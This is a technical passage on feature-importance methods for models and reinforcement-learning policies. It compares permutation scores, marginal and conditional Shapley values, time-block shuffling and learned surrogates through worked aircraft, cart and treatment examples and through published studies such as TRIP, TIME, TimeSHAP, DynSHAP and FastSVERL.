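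The correct score also depends on what the analyst wants to know. In the ten-feature simulation, Hooker and Mentch based the correct score on the coefficients, which gives x₁ a score of 2 × 1/12 = 0.167 at any correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues based it on the information that a feature adds to the others, which gives x₁ a score of 0.167 without correlation but 0.033 when the correlation is 0.9. The linear model's score for x₁ stays the same as the correlation rises, so at 0.9 it is correct by Hooker and Mentch's standard but five times too high by that of Borgonovo and colleagues.

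Zhu and Apley argue that underestimating the importance of a correlated input is as serious as extrapolation. In their example, a model has two inputs with equal coefficients and a strong negative correlation, so their effects nearly cancel in the data and the output hardly varies. A method that only divides up this variation gives both inputs a score close to 0, although either would have a large effect if the correlation broke down. The argument is persuasive for policies because faults like a stuck gauge or a leaking tank break such correlations.

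The two problems can be hard to tell apart on real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values in the inputs to a trained forest, but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. The high rank may be due to extrapolation. But a new forest can learn to use the season instead, so the low rank doesn't prove that the original forest made little use of temperature.

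### A test for extrapolation

*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a way to detect extrapolation in random forests before trusting their permutation scores. The method measures how far each altered row is from the training rows that determine its prediction.

1. Add a column of random numbers between 0 and 1 to the data, then train the forest.
2. Shuffle one feature. For each altered row, average its distance to the training rows that share a leaf with it, across all the trees.
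3. Restore the feature, shuffle the random column and measure the distances again. This column is independent of all the others, so shuffling it creates no implausible inputs.
4. For each row, subtract the second distance from the first, and average the differences.
5. Swap the two distances in randomly chosen rows and recompute the average. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of these averages that are more extreme than the original one.

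For the aircraft, suppose each tree splits once, on either the clock or the gauge. Shuffling the random column leaves each row in a leaf where the training rows have the same clock and gauge readings as it does, so the average distance is 0.33, all from the random column. Shuffling the clock moves half the rows to (1, 0) or (0, 1), where every training row in the leaf differs from the shuffled row in one of the two readings. The average distance rises to 0.70, a difference the test would easily detect in a long log.

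Foote and Krizanc ran the test on simulated datasets with 500 rows and eight features. When two features had a correlation of 0.75 and the rest were independent, the p-values for the pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the others were well above 0.5. The test also flagged the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated but completely dependent. In a third simulation, with two blocks of three correlated features, ordinary shuffling ranked the two independent features last, whereas conditional replacement ranked them first.

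The ground truth was the scores from conditional replacement, so a gap between permutation and conditional scores can reflect shared credit as well as extrapolation. In the first simulation, the correlated features each have a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1. A perfect linear model would give each a permutation score of 2 and a conditional score of 2 × (1 − 0.75²) = 0.875, with no extrapolation error. A gap between the two scores therefore doesn't confirm that the test has found a harmful extrapolation. The evidence that the test separates dependent from independent features is stronger because it doesn't rely on the conditional scores.

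Scores can be unreliable even when the test result is not significant. In the fourth simulation, one block of features had a correlation of only 0.25. Their scores were slightly inflated, even though half of their p-values fell roughly between 0.3 and 0.75. The inflation did not change the ranking in this case, but Foote and Krizanc caution that it could when several features have similar scores. They advise against treating 0.05 as a cutoff.

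The test also loses power when there are many features, because distances in high-dimensional data become more alike. With 50 to 150 rows, the p-values of dependent features rose as Foote and Krizanc increased the number of features from 10 to 250, with every distance measure they used. In a prostate cancer study, they first condensed 630 genes into seven combinations. That left 34 test rows, too few for strong evidence either way.

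A neural network has no leaves, so an analyst would have to train a forest to imitate the policy's actions and test that instead. The result would describe the log and the forest, but not how the network extrapolates. All the aircraft policies would get the same result because they produce the same log. Even for a forest, the test measures distances between inputs, not changes in output. The error can be large at a small distance if the output changes sharply nearby, while a large distance may cause no error if the function continues smoothly, as the average of the clock and the gauge does.

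## What goes wrong when inputs are correlated with time

Two inputs with no direct connection can still be correlated because both change over an episode. Time also affects the scores in three other ways. Neighbouring rows of the log contain almost the same information, inputs that record the recent past must agree with each other exactly, and the action at one step helps determine the inputs at the next. These effects need different remedies.

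### A trend that two inputs share

Suppose a policy reads two sensors, A and B, neither of which affects the other. Each reading equals the time t, which runs evenly from 0 to 1 over an episode, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two noise terms are independent, so the covariance of A and B is the variance of t, and their correlation is

Var(t) / (Var(t) + 0.1²)

A quantity spread evenly over an interval of width w has a variance of w²/12. Over the whole episode, the variance of t is 0.083 and the correlation is 0.083/0.093 = 0.89. Within one tenth of the episode, the variance of t is 0.00083 and the correlation falls to 0.00083/0.01083 = 0.08.

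| Share of the episode | Correlation of A and B |
|---|---|
| All | 0.89 |
| One half | 0.68 |
| One fifth | 0.25 |
| One tenth | 0.08 |
| One twentieth | 0.02 |

An analyst can divide the episodes into time blocks and shuffle a column only within each block, so that each row receives a value from a similar stage of an episode. In the log, the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.14. Shuffling A across the whole log raises this to 0.43, but shuffling it within ten equal time blocks raises it only to 0.15. The altered rows then look much like real ones, so the policy extrapolates little.

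Blocks that are too wide leave much of the correlation in place, since it is still 0.68 within half an episode. Narrow blocks don't help if the link between the inputs is physical. An aircraft's total weight includes its fuel, so the two fall together in every block, however short. If B were a second reading of A with an error of 0.02, their correlation would be 0.998 over the episode and 0.98 within a tenth of it. A condition that affects both inputs for a whole episode also keeps them correlated within narrow blocks. A flight into a headwind burns more fuel and covers less ground, so at any given minute the flights with less fuel left have also covered less distance.

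Block shuffling also hides any influence that acts only through the trend. Suppose the policy's action is the sum of a noise-free clock and sensor A. With squared changes, the score is twice the variance of the shuffled input. Shuffling the whole log gives the clock a score of 0.167 and the sensor 0.187. Shuffling within each tenth of the log gives the clock 0.0017 and the sensor 0.022, so the sensor looks 13 times as important as the clock, although the policy has not changed. The clock scores low because the block score measures how the action responds to an input's departures from its usual value at that stage, and a clock hardly departs from that value.

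In the aircraft example, neither the clock reading nor the gauge reading changes within a block that lies entirely early or entirely late in the flight. Shuffling within such a block leaves every row unchanged, so both inputs score 0 whether the policy needs only the clock, only the gauge, or both.

### When the clock is an input

A high score for the clock can indicate a sensible policy. Suppose a delivery robot must return to its depot before closing time. It should accept another job with an hour left but not with five minutes left, even if its position, battery and load are the same, because the right action depends on the time itself. The aircraft, by contrast, needs to throttle back because its fuel is low, and the time is only correlated with the fuel level.

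Shuffling can't distinguish these cases, because under the clock-only policy the clock scores 1/2 whether the designers wanted a schedule or the clock is a proxy for the fuel level. The score correctly describes the function's reliance on the clock, but not whether that reliance is justified. An analyst can find out by breaking the link between clock and fuel in a simulator, for instance by starting some flights with half a tank. If the correct action still follows the clock, the policy is right to use a schedule. If the correct action changes with the fuel level instead, the clock is only a proxy, and the clock-only policy will throttle back too late on those flights.

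The clock's score is also especially vulnerable to errors from extrapolation, because a shuffled clock reading is inconsistent with every input that drifts, while a shuffled reading from one sensor may still fit most of the other inputs.

A policy can still follow a schedule when the clock is left out of its observation. If ten inputs each equal the time plus independent noise of 0.1, their average gives the time with an error of about 0.1/√10 = 0.03, so a policy could use the average as a clock. Each input would then have a squared permutation score of only 0.002, compared with 0.167 for a real clock, and none of them would look like a clock.

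### 10,000 rows that are worth 256

A long log can contain much less information than its number of rows suggests. For N independent readings with standard deviation σ, the variance of their mean is σ²/N. If the correlation between readings k steps apart is ρᵏ, and the feature has no trend, the variance in a long log is approximately

(σ²/N)(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …) = (σ²/N) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.95, the last factor is 1.95/0.05 = 39, so a log of 10,000 steps estimates the mean about as precisely as 10,000/39 ≈ 256 independent readings. The standard error is 6% of σ instead of 1%.

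The equivalent number of independent rows depends on what the analyst averages. A linear policy's squared score depends on the feature's variance, so the relevant autocorrelation is that of the squared deviations from the mean. For a normally distributed feature, this is 0.95², or about 0.90, and the same log is equivalent to about 512 independent rows for estimating the score.

Even these figures can be too optimistic, because some conditions last for a whole episode. If the wind is steady during each flight, ten flights provide only ten examples of wind, whether each flight has 100 rows or 10,000. The analyst should compute the uncertainty over episodes, for example by drawing ten flights at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, recomputing the score from those flights, and doing this several hundred times. The spread of the resulting scores estimates the uncertainty, though only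 roughly with so few flights. The spread across repeated shuffles of a single log measures only the randomness of the shuffling.

Autocorrelation also makes unrelated inputs look related. If two independent features each have an autocorrelation of 0.95, their correlation in an episode of 1,000 steps is typically about 0.14 away from zero, compared with 0.03 for independent rows. An ordinary permutation test for dependence at the 5% level would give a false positive for about two thirds of such pairs. Mehta, Chung and colleagues (2019) explain in *Independence Testing for Multivariate Time Series* that the ordinary test is invalid for time series, and they replace it with block permutation, which moves whole runs of consecutive rows and keeps the order within each run. This is the opposite of shuffling within time blocks, which keeps each value near its original time but destroys the order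 within each block.

Another approach is to slide one column along the other, which preserves the autocorrelation of both series. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (Liang, Dyson and colleagues, 2026) studies this for problems such as deciding whether two gravitational-wave detectors have picked up the same event, and proves limits on the rate of false positives. But this guarantee, like the test by Mehta and colleagues, assumes that the series are stationary, meaning that their distribution doesn't change over time.

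A drifting input violates that assumption. If the analyst shifts sensor B by half an episode and wraps the end of its column around to the beginning, as one earlier test does, its correlation with A changes from 0.89 to −0.45. The original 0.89 then looks like strong evidence of a link, even though the sensors share only the trend.

### Inputs that record the recent past

If a policy acts only on the current row, the order of the rows doesn't affect its permutation scores. Many policies also need information about the past. Some receive several past observations stacked together, and others are recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next in a set of internal numbers called the hidden state.

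The laws of motion limit how much stacked observations can differ. Suppose a cart moves along a 10-metre track at up to 1 metre per second, and its policy receives the current position and the position 0.1 seconds ago. In the log, the two never differ by more than 0.1 metres. If the cart spends equal time on all parts of the track and the analyst shuffles the previous position across rows, the two differ by 3.3 metres on average, which implies a speed of 33 metres per second. About 98% of the altered rows imply a speed above the cart's maximum. A policy that brakes in proportion to the cart's speed would output actions far outside its normal range.

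Shuffling within time blocks doesn't solve this. If the cart is moving at full speed and the blocks last one second, the average implied speed is still over 3 metres per second. Adding velocity as a third input creates another exact relation, since velocity must equal the change in position divided by 0.1 seconds. Shuffling any one of the three inputs then makes it inconsistent with the other two.

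Replacing single steps can also underestimate the importance of a smooth input. Suppose the action is the average of the last ten readings of a sensor with variance σ² and autocorrelation 0.95, and the score is the mean squared change in the action. Replacing one reading with a random one gives a score of 2 × 0.1² × σ² = 0.02σ², so the ten scores add up to 0.2σ². Replacing all ten with a run of readings from another episode gives 1.7σ², more than eight times as much, because the readings in a run tend to be high or low together.

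*Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2021) presents TIME, a permutation method for models that take time series as input. For each feature, TIME swaps the whole sequence of values with that of another recorded case and measures the increase in prediction error. It then looks for the longest stretches at the start and end of the sequence that it can swap with little effect on the error, which leaves the window that matters. Finally, it shuffles the values within this window to test whether their order matters.

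Sood and Craven generated 100 datasets, each with 10 features and 20 time steps, and built models that used five of the features. They compared TIME with shuffling each time step separately and with SAGE, a method related to SHAP that scores inputs over a whole dataset.

| Method | Relevant features found | Share of reported features that were irrelevant | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 93.0% | 3.7% | 371 seconds |
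| Single-step shuffling | 83.6% | 16.4% | 1,478 seconds |
| SAGE | 80.6% | 19.4% | 15,318 seconds |

The comparison favours TIME in two ways. The other methods had to report exactly five features, so every relevant feature they missed added an irrelevant one to their list, while TIME could report fewer. The models also matched TIME's assumption that each feature acts through a single window.

They also applied TIME to a recurrent network that predicts deaths in intensive care from 48 hours of data. It selected 31 of the 76 features, with time windows mostly in the later hours. A network retrained on only these features and windows did almost as well as the original. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.836, against 0.838 for the original, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Networks trained on random selections averaged 0.801. The selection therefore contains most of the useful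 information, but a retrained network may use it differently from the original.

Window swapping keeps the sequence of values inside the window realistic, but it can create a jump at either end. It also breaks the relationship between the feature and the others at the same moment, as Sood and Craven acknowledge. In the cart example, swapping both positions for a pair from another run would imply a possible speed, but that speed would not match the separate velocity input. TIME also needs sequences of equal length, but a policy's episodes may end early because of a crash.

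### Windows and events as players

Shapley methods can save computation by treating a stretch of time as one player. In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022) merged every ten neighbouring points in series of 120 hourly steps, which gave each variable 12 players instead of 120 and cut computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP. The explanation is less detailed, because a single score covers ten hours. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Serramazza, Papadeas and colleagues (2025) compare eight ways of choosing the boundaries between stretches.

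If an analyst changes only the latest input to a recurrent network and leaves the hidden state alone, that input gets all the credit, however much the network relies on its memory. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) instead changes the whole input sequence and recomputes the hidden state. A Shapley player can be one feature at all times, one event with all its features, or a single feature at a single event. Masked inputs are replaced with their training averages.

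Bento and colleagues tested their Shapley value method, TimeSHAP, on a network that detects bank-account theft from a customer's logins, payments and changes of settings. Half the sequences had more than 138 events, so they merged the older events into one player when those events' combined contribution was small. This reduced the median number of players to 14. In the sequences that the network flagged as theft, the latest event contributed 41% of the score on average. In one case, the current payment contributed almost nothing (0.001), while a change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. The network had apparently detected the theft before the payment.

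The customer's age had a high score, and a later audit independently supported this by finding that the network raised more false alarms for older customers. The scores for individual events are less dependable. Even after merging, their standard deviation over ten runs was 0.98 times their mean. The average events used as replacements are also unrealistic, since a real event is a login, a payment or a change of settings, never a mixture of the three.

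### The right moment but the wrong feature

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested such scores against a known answer by creating 70 synthetic datasets in which they controlled where the information was. Each example had 50 features and 50 time steps. They filled the grid with random series, then raised the values in certain cells for one class and lowered them for the other. They trained several kinds of network to tell the classes apart and reported results only for networks that were more than 95% accurate.

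Ismail and colleagues applied Captum's implementations of feature permutation and Shapley value sampling, along with several gradient-based methods. They measured the share of each method's total score that fell on informative cells, and how much accuracy the network lost when they replaced the top-scoring cells. They drew the replacements from the distribution that generated the data, which avoids some of the unrealistic values that a default of zero would introduce.

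Most methods found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly all the features in those steps, whether or not the features were informative. Many results were close to those of a random ranking. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of method did.

Correlation between features can't explain this failure, because the underlying series were independent of each other. Autocorrelation is not a sufficient explanation either, because one of the seven types of series was noise with no correlation between steps. The maps were much better when a network treated the grid as an image, or when the researchers rearranged the same data into a single long series. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to distinguish time from features, but leave the exact mechanism open.

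One proposed correction scores the time steps first, then the features within the important steps, and multiplies the two results. With gradient scores on one type of network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.33 to 0.40 on one dataset and from 0.23 to 0.34 on another. The correction would take a lot of computation with Shapley sampling. With 25 orderings, scoring the 2,500 cells once takes about 62,500 calls, and the correction could require up to 2,551 such rounds, or about 160 million calls.

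Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable result in *Time to Focus*, using a convolutional network on five datasets of real recordings and one simulated dataset. They started from a series of zeros and restored the highest-scoring points until the network matched 90% of its original predictions. On a set of heartbeat recordings, this took 6% of the points with feature permutation and 10% with Shapley sampling.

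The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Three of the six datasets, including the heartbeats, have only one feature, so a method only has to find the right moment. On the dataset with the most features, 144, Shapley sampling needed 68% of the points. Feature permutation did better there, at 25%, but in every column of the table its figures match those for replacing each point with a fixed value, so they may not be separate evidence about shuffling. The partly restored series are also unlike any in the network's training data.

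### DynSHAP and realistic histories

The methods so far choose which values to replace together, but they don't make the replacements fit the remaining values. Some researchers avoid this problem by not using the scores. Nguyen, Vasconcellos and colleagues (2023) used permutation importance and SHAP for models given a summary table of each patient, but judged both methods unsuitable for models given the full history (*Multivariate longitudinal data for survival analysis of cardiovascular event prediction*).

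In *DynSHAP*, Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026) try to make the replaced histories more realistic. Their models predict a patient's chance of survival over time from repeated measurements, and each player is one feature in one time period. Two versions of DynSHAP use marginal replacement. A third, Temporal DynSHAP, predicts each missing value from the previous period with a linear regression and adds random noise. The regression only runs forward in time, so a known later value doesn't influence the replacement for an earlier one, and the two may be inconsistent.

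Anokhina and colleagues simulated 2,000 patients with four features, including one that was strongly autocorrelated and another that had no effect. They trained two neural networks on the data and measured how far each version's scores were from the correct ones.

| Version | Error for DySurv | Error for Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Marginal, by regression | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
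| Marginal, by random orderings | 0.0065 | 0.0134 |
| Random numbers | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

The temporal version halved the error for one network but doubled it for Dynamic-DeepHit, where it did no better than random numbers on this measure. That poor result is more striking because the "correct" scores came from conditional replacement with the true distributions, which favours a method that approximates the same procedure.

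The regressions may also introduce errors. When features are independent, marginal and conditional replacement should give the same Shapley values. In further tests on such data, with a linear model whose exact Shapley values are known, the marginal versions had almost no error, while the temporal version had an error of 0.05. Anokhina and colleagues suggest that the regressions found relationships that did not exist.

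For Dynamic-DeepHit on liver patients' records, the marginal version attributed nearly all the importance to the last period, while the temporal version attributed more to earlier periods. It is unclear which is right. The test on real data replaces important values with background data, which favours marginal replacement, just as the simulation favours conditional replacement.

### When the action changes the next input

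A policy's past actions often affect its present inputs, and a score computed row by row can give those inputs credit that belongs to an earlier input. For example, suppose a treatment policy checks a patient's blood pressure only at the first of 12 steps. It gives a dose of 1 if the pressure is low and 0 otherwise, then repeats the previous dose at every later step. Half of all pressure readings are low, and the previous-dose input is 0 at the first step.

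Shuffling blood pressure can change the action only at the first step, and does so for half the patients, so its score is 1/12 × 1/2 = 0.04. Shuffling the previous dose changes the action in half of the other rows, so its score is 11/12 × 1/2 = 0.46. The first blood-pressure reading determines the entire treatment, yet the previous dose looks 11 times as important. If the analyst swaps that reading and reruns the treatment, so that later doses follow from the first one, half the patients receive the opposite dose at all 12 steps, and the average change is 0.5 instead of 0.04.

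The fluid given in the previous four hours was usually the top feature for Gross's sepsis policy. Gross suspects that the policy is repeating itself regardless of the patient's condition, but past doses may instead be carrying information about the patient's earlier condition. The ranking alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

None of the tests of time-series methods described above includes this feedback. Ismail and colleagues used fixed artificial series, and the hospital networks predict outcomes without choosing treatments. The account-theft test comes closest, since blocking a payment could change what the thief does next, but Bento and colleagues explain recorded sequences, in which later events stay the same whatever the network outputs. At a single step, a recurrent policy resembles these networks because it turns a history into one output, so it is likely to be hard to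 find the right feature when explaining single actions too. Kim and Park's robot-arm study did include feedback, because they reran every altered task, but the correct scores were unknown.

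## Replacing inputs with plausible values, grouping them, or retraining

Many errors in these scores come from giving the policy combinations of inputs it would never receive. The most direct fix is to draw replacement values that are plausible given the unchanged inputs. An analyst can also replace correlated inputs as a group, or train a new policy without the input being scored and measure its performance. Each fix avoids at least some implausible inputs but also changes what the score measures.

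### Replacements that fit the known inputs

Let x be the state to explain, S the set of known features and X a random state from those the policy visits. The two main characteristic functions for a policy f are

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Only the conditional rule, which SVERL uses, restricts the hidden values to those from visited states that match x on the known features. If the known and hidden features are independent, this restriction does not change the payoff.

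The aircraft at (1, 1) is late in its flight and low on fuel. When only the clock is known, marginal replacement averages the policy's outputs at (1, 0) and (1, 1). Conditional replacement uses only the log rows where the clock is 1, and all of those are (1, 1).

| Known features | Log rows averaged | Payoff under every policy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 1/2 |
| Clock | (1, 1) | 1 |
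| Gauge | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 |

Whichever input comes first raises the payoff from 1/2 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4. The clock-only, gauge-only, both-needed and spike policies all get these values, although the spike policy's marginal values were 2.75 and −2.25. This method avoids implausible inputs, but its values no longer distinguish the policies. The gauge gets half the credit even under the clock-only policy, which never reads it.

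For any log, the conditional formula averages outputs only at the visited states, so two policies that visit the same states and act identically there have identical conditional Shapley values, even if they would act differently elsewhere. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses conditional replacement for policies that play Atari games, because masking features may give the policy states unlike its training data. One of the paper's Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout its recorded games, and all its inputs had negligible scores. Those scores describe the recorded games correctly, but they can't show whether the agent would react to an input in some other situation.

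Inputs that usually agree give a similar result. Suppose the clock and gauge disagree in 5% of the log rows, split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the clock-only policy at (1, 1), knowing the clock still gives a payoff of 1. Knowing only the gauge gives 0.95, because the clock reads 1 in 95% of the low-fuel rows. The clock's conditional value is then (0.5 + 0.05)/2 = 0.275, and the gauge's is (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225. Marginal replacement gives the clock 0.5 and the gauge 0.

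In a linear policy, correlation moves credit from one input to another. Chen and colleagues (2020) use the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), where each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the features are independent, the Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ instead have correlation ρ, the expected value of either one is ρ when the other is known to be 1. The payoff is then 2 + 3ρ with x₂ alone, 3 + 2ρ with x₃ alone and 5 with both, so the Shapley values are 2 + ρ/2 for x₂ and 3 − ρ/2 for x₃. At a correlation of 0.9 they are 2.45 and 2.55, almost equal, although the coefficient of x₃ is 1.5 times that of x₂.

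### Should an unused input get credit?

Researchers disagree about whether this sharing is desirable. Chen and colleagues report that Aas, Jullum and Løland use conditional replacement, as do Frye and colleagues. Sundararajan and Najmi, like Janzing and colleagues, instead favour methods that break the link between known and hidden features.

The main argument for conditional replacement is that the alternative evaluates the model on impossible data. Beechey and colleagues apply this argument to reinforcement learning. A Shapley value measures how behaviour changes as features become known, and they argue that this change can't be interpreted if the policy's input isn't a valid state. They also prove that, among all rules that choose action probabilities from the known features alone, the conditional average has the smallest expected squared difference from the policy's own probabilities.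 For the clock-only aircraft, the best copy that sees only the gauge throttles back when fuel is low. This reproduces every action in the log, so hiding the clock doesn't make the copy less accurate.

The argument from impossible states is strongest when no fault could produce the combination of inputs. If software calculates a distance from two positions, the three numbers will agree even when a position sensor fails. But a gauge stuck at "full" would send (1, 0) to the policy late in the flight, and an operator needs to know what the policy would do. Marginal replacement suits this question because, as Chen and colleagues explain in their 2022 survey, it can represent an intervention on the number that enters the model rather than on the real quantity the number describes.

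Both Janzing et al. and Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional replacement gives credit to inputs the model never uses. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is f = y², and the data also include a feature x, which the model ignores. Almost every row has x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, but in one very rare row both are 5. Either value identifies that row, so x and y each get a score of 11.25, half the difference between the row's output of 25 and the average output of 2.5. Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features, and the other seven still had nonzero conditional scores. Someone who had removed a sensitive feature from a model could wrongly conclude that the model still used it.

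Beechey and colleagues reply that learned functions rarely leave an input completely unused in practice. But the objection also applies to inputs with a small influence. The aircraft policy f = 0.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ has marginal Shapley values of 0.485 and 0.015 at (1, 1), while its conditional values are both 0.25.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object that conditional replacement violates linearity, but this objection is weaker. They add the model g = x to f = y². At the rare row, y gets 22.5 for f and nothing for g, but 13.25 for the sum. These values treat y as the only feature of f and x as the only feature of g, while the sum has both. If both features are players throughout, y gets 11.25 for f, 2 for g and 13.25 for the sum, as linearity requires.

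The example shows that conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the explanation of a mortality model that didn't use it, the other features became relatively less important. Likewise, if the aircraft had a second clock that the policy never read, the two clocks and the gauge would get 1/6 each.

Even the sign of a conditional score can mislead. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, f = 100x + y and the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. When x is 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers y's conditional Shapley value from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y is 0 only in the row where x is 1, so y = 0 implies a high output.

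Knowing which inputs cause others can determine how to divide the credit, but it doesn't reveal which input the policy reads. Asymmetric Shapley values allow only orderings in which causes come before their effects. Since fuel burns as time passes, the clock would always come before the gauge. With conditional replacement, the clock would then get a credit of 1/2 and the gauge 0, even for the policy that reads only the gauge. Chen and colleagues also write in their survey that the causal structure is unknown in most applications.

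These arguments support Chen and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that the choice of how to replace inputs depends on the purpose. An engineer who uses marginal replacement to find which input the policy reads still has to check whether the outputs on mixed rows are believable.

Retraining the model may be a faster way than conditional replacement to learn how the inputs relate to the output. In their gene experiment, Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model with an Elastic Net penalty, which spreads weight across correlated inputs. Marginal replacement on this model found the relevant genes about as well as conditional replacement on the original one. Fitting the new model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Retraining doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing policy, because the resulting explanation applies to a different model.

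### Estimating the hidden inputs

Conditional replacement requires the distribution of the hidden inputs given the known ones. With two binary inputs, an analyst can select the matching log rows, but with continuous inputs the only match may be the explained row itself. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each value in that row appears in no other row, any single feature identifies the row, so the first feature in each ordering gets all the credit. Averaged over the orderings, all features then get the same score, whatever the model does. A precise clock has nearly this effect in a policy's log, since ten flights contain at most ten rows with any given clock reading.

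Analysts can accept near matches instead of exact ones. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations and found that the scores changed with the tolerance. Near matches also quickly become rare as more features have to match. If a tenth of the rows match on each feature and the features vary independently, a log of 10,000 rows has about 1,000 matches on one feature, ten on three features and one on four.

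The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues describes several ways to fit a model of the hidden features given the known ones. If the features are jointly normal, a formula gives this conditional distribution. For two features with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, x₂ given x₁ has a mean of ρx₁ and a variance of 1 − ρ². A Gaussian copula extends this to features with distributions of any shape by first converting each value to the normal value at the same percentile.

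Both approaches are fast, but they can be badly biased if the features depend on each other in some other way. In the earlier car example, they would treat the steering angle and sideways force as independent because the two are uncorrelated. Conditional replacement would then become marginal replacement without warning.

A more flexible option is a generative neural network that takes any subset of features and samples values for the rest. The analyst runs the policy on these samples and averages the outputs. The network has to learn a conditional distribution for every subset, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features, so checking them all is hard. If some samples are implausible, the policy is again extrapolating.

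A learned surrogate avoids running the policy on generated samples. This second network receives a visited state with some features replaced by a marker, and learns to predict what the policy does in the full state. Unlike the policy, the surrogate has trained with the marker, so the marker causes no trouble. Suppose the policy outputs 0 in half of the states that match the visible features and 1 in the other half. If the surrogate predicts a value a for these states, its average squared error is a²/2 + (1 − a)²/2, which is smallest at a = 1/2. Training by squared error therefore moves the surrogate towards the policy's average output given the visible features. Frye and colleagues found surrogates more accurate than generative models, and Chen and colleagues consider these two approaches the most promising.

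Any error in the estimated payoffs carries over into the scores. Suppose a surrogate for the clock-only policy at (1, 1) returns 0.9 instead of 1 when only the clock is known, and is otherwise correct. The clock's value becomes (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2 and the gauge's becomes (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3, so the gauge ranks first even though the policy doesn't use it. The two values still add up to 1/2, so checking efficiency would not reveal the error, and sampling more orderings would not correct it. Analysts usually can't measure the error, because the true conditional averages are known only in simple cases such as simulated normal data.

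### FastSVERL

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* uses learned surrogates to make SVERL's conditional Shapley values affordable. FastSVERL replaces the exact calculation with neural networks:

1. A surrogate learns to predict the policy's action probabilities from partly hidden states.
2. A second network learns to output the Shapley values of all the features in a state at once. During training, it receives a penalty when its values for the features in a random subset S don't add up to v(S) − v(∅). The subsets have the same weights as in KernelSHAP.
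3. A final correction divides any remaining gap equally among the features, so that the values have the right total.

To compute scores for return, FastSVERL trains another network, a single value network that takes the explained state and the subset of hidden features as extra inputs. Otherwise, estimating the return for each combination of state and subset would be a separate learning problem.

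The researchers checked the results in a small version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values. All the networks they tested there had a mean squared error below 0.01, but an error near that limit would mean a typical mistake of about 0.1, which is large compared with a Shapley value of 0.25. Networks trained on another network's estimates were less accurate than those trained on exact values.

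The method also ran on versions of Mastermind with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. Training took about 0.7 to 1.3 million updates per network and did not grow noticeably with the size of the game. No exact values are available for comparison at this scale, and a low training error shows only that the second network matches the surrogate's outputs, including its mistakes. In one example position, the rows for unused guesses had almost no influence and recent guesses had the most, which is plausible but not a test of accuracy.

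The explanation networks can also learn while the policy is still changing. In the small game, their error stayed fairly low when they received 10 or 50 updates for each policy update. With only one or two updates, the error rose sharply when the policy improved quickly.

A variant drops the surrogate and uses the policy's output in one random matching state at each training step. Each sample is noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact averages. Matching states are easy to find among 53 states, but the sparsity problem returns when inputs are continuous. The paper names continuous state spaces as a key remaining challenge because stored experiences cover them only thinly. FastSVERL reduces the computation needed for conditional Shapley values without changing what they measure, so for the aircraft,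 a perfect approximation would still give 1/4 and 1/4 under every policy.

### Conditional shuffling and knockoffs

Feature permutation can also use plausible replacements. In 2008, Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests that shuffles a feature only among similar rows. For each tree, they divide the data into cells at the points where the tree splits the correlated features, then shuffle the feature of interest within each cell. Shuffling within time blocks is a simpler version that defines the cells by time alone. In both versions, wide cells still produce implausible inputs, and narrow cells may hold too few rows to shuffle.

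In the aircraft's log, all rows with the same gauge reading have the same clock reading. Conditional shuffling therefore changes nothing, and both inputs score 0 under every policy. Conditional Shapley values divide the information the inputs share, but conditional shuffling measures only the information each input adds to all the others. An analyst who discarded every input with a score of 0 would discard both the clock and the gauge.

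However, an unused input always scores 0 under conditional shuffling, because changing it can't change the output. In the log where the clock and gauge disagree in 5% of rows, the clock scores 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 for the clock-only policy, and the gauge scores 0. These scores identify the input that the policy uses, although the clock's score is only about a fifth of the 0.5 from ordinary shuffling.

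For a linear policy with normally distributed inputs, the squared version of the score is 2b² Var(x)(1 − R²), where b is the policy's coefficient on the input x and R² is the share of the input's variance that the other inputs predict. Correlated inputs therefore score lower even if the policy extrapolates perfectly. Inputs linked by an exact relation, like the cart's two positions and its velocity, all score 0, even if the policy responds only to them.

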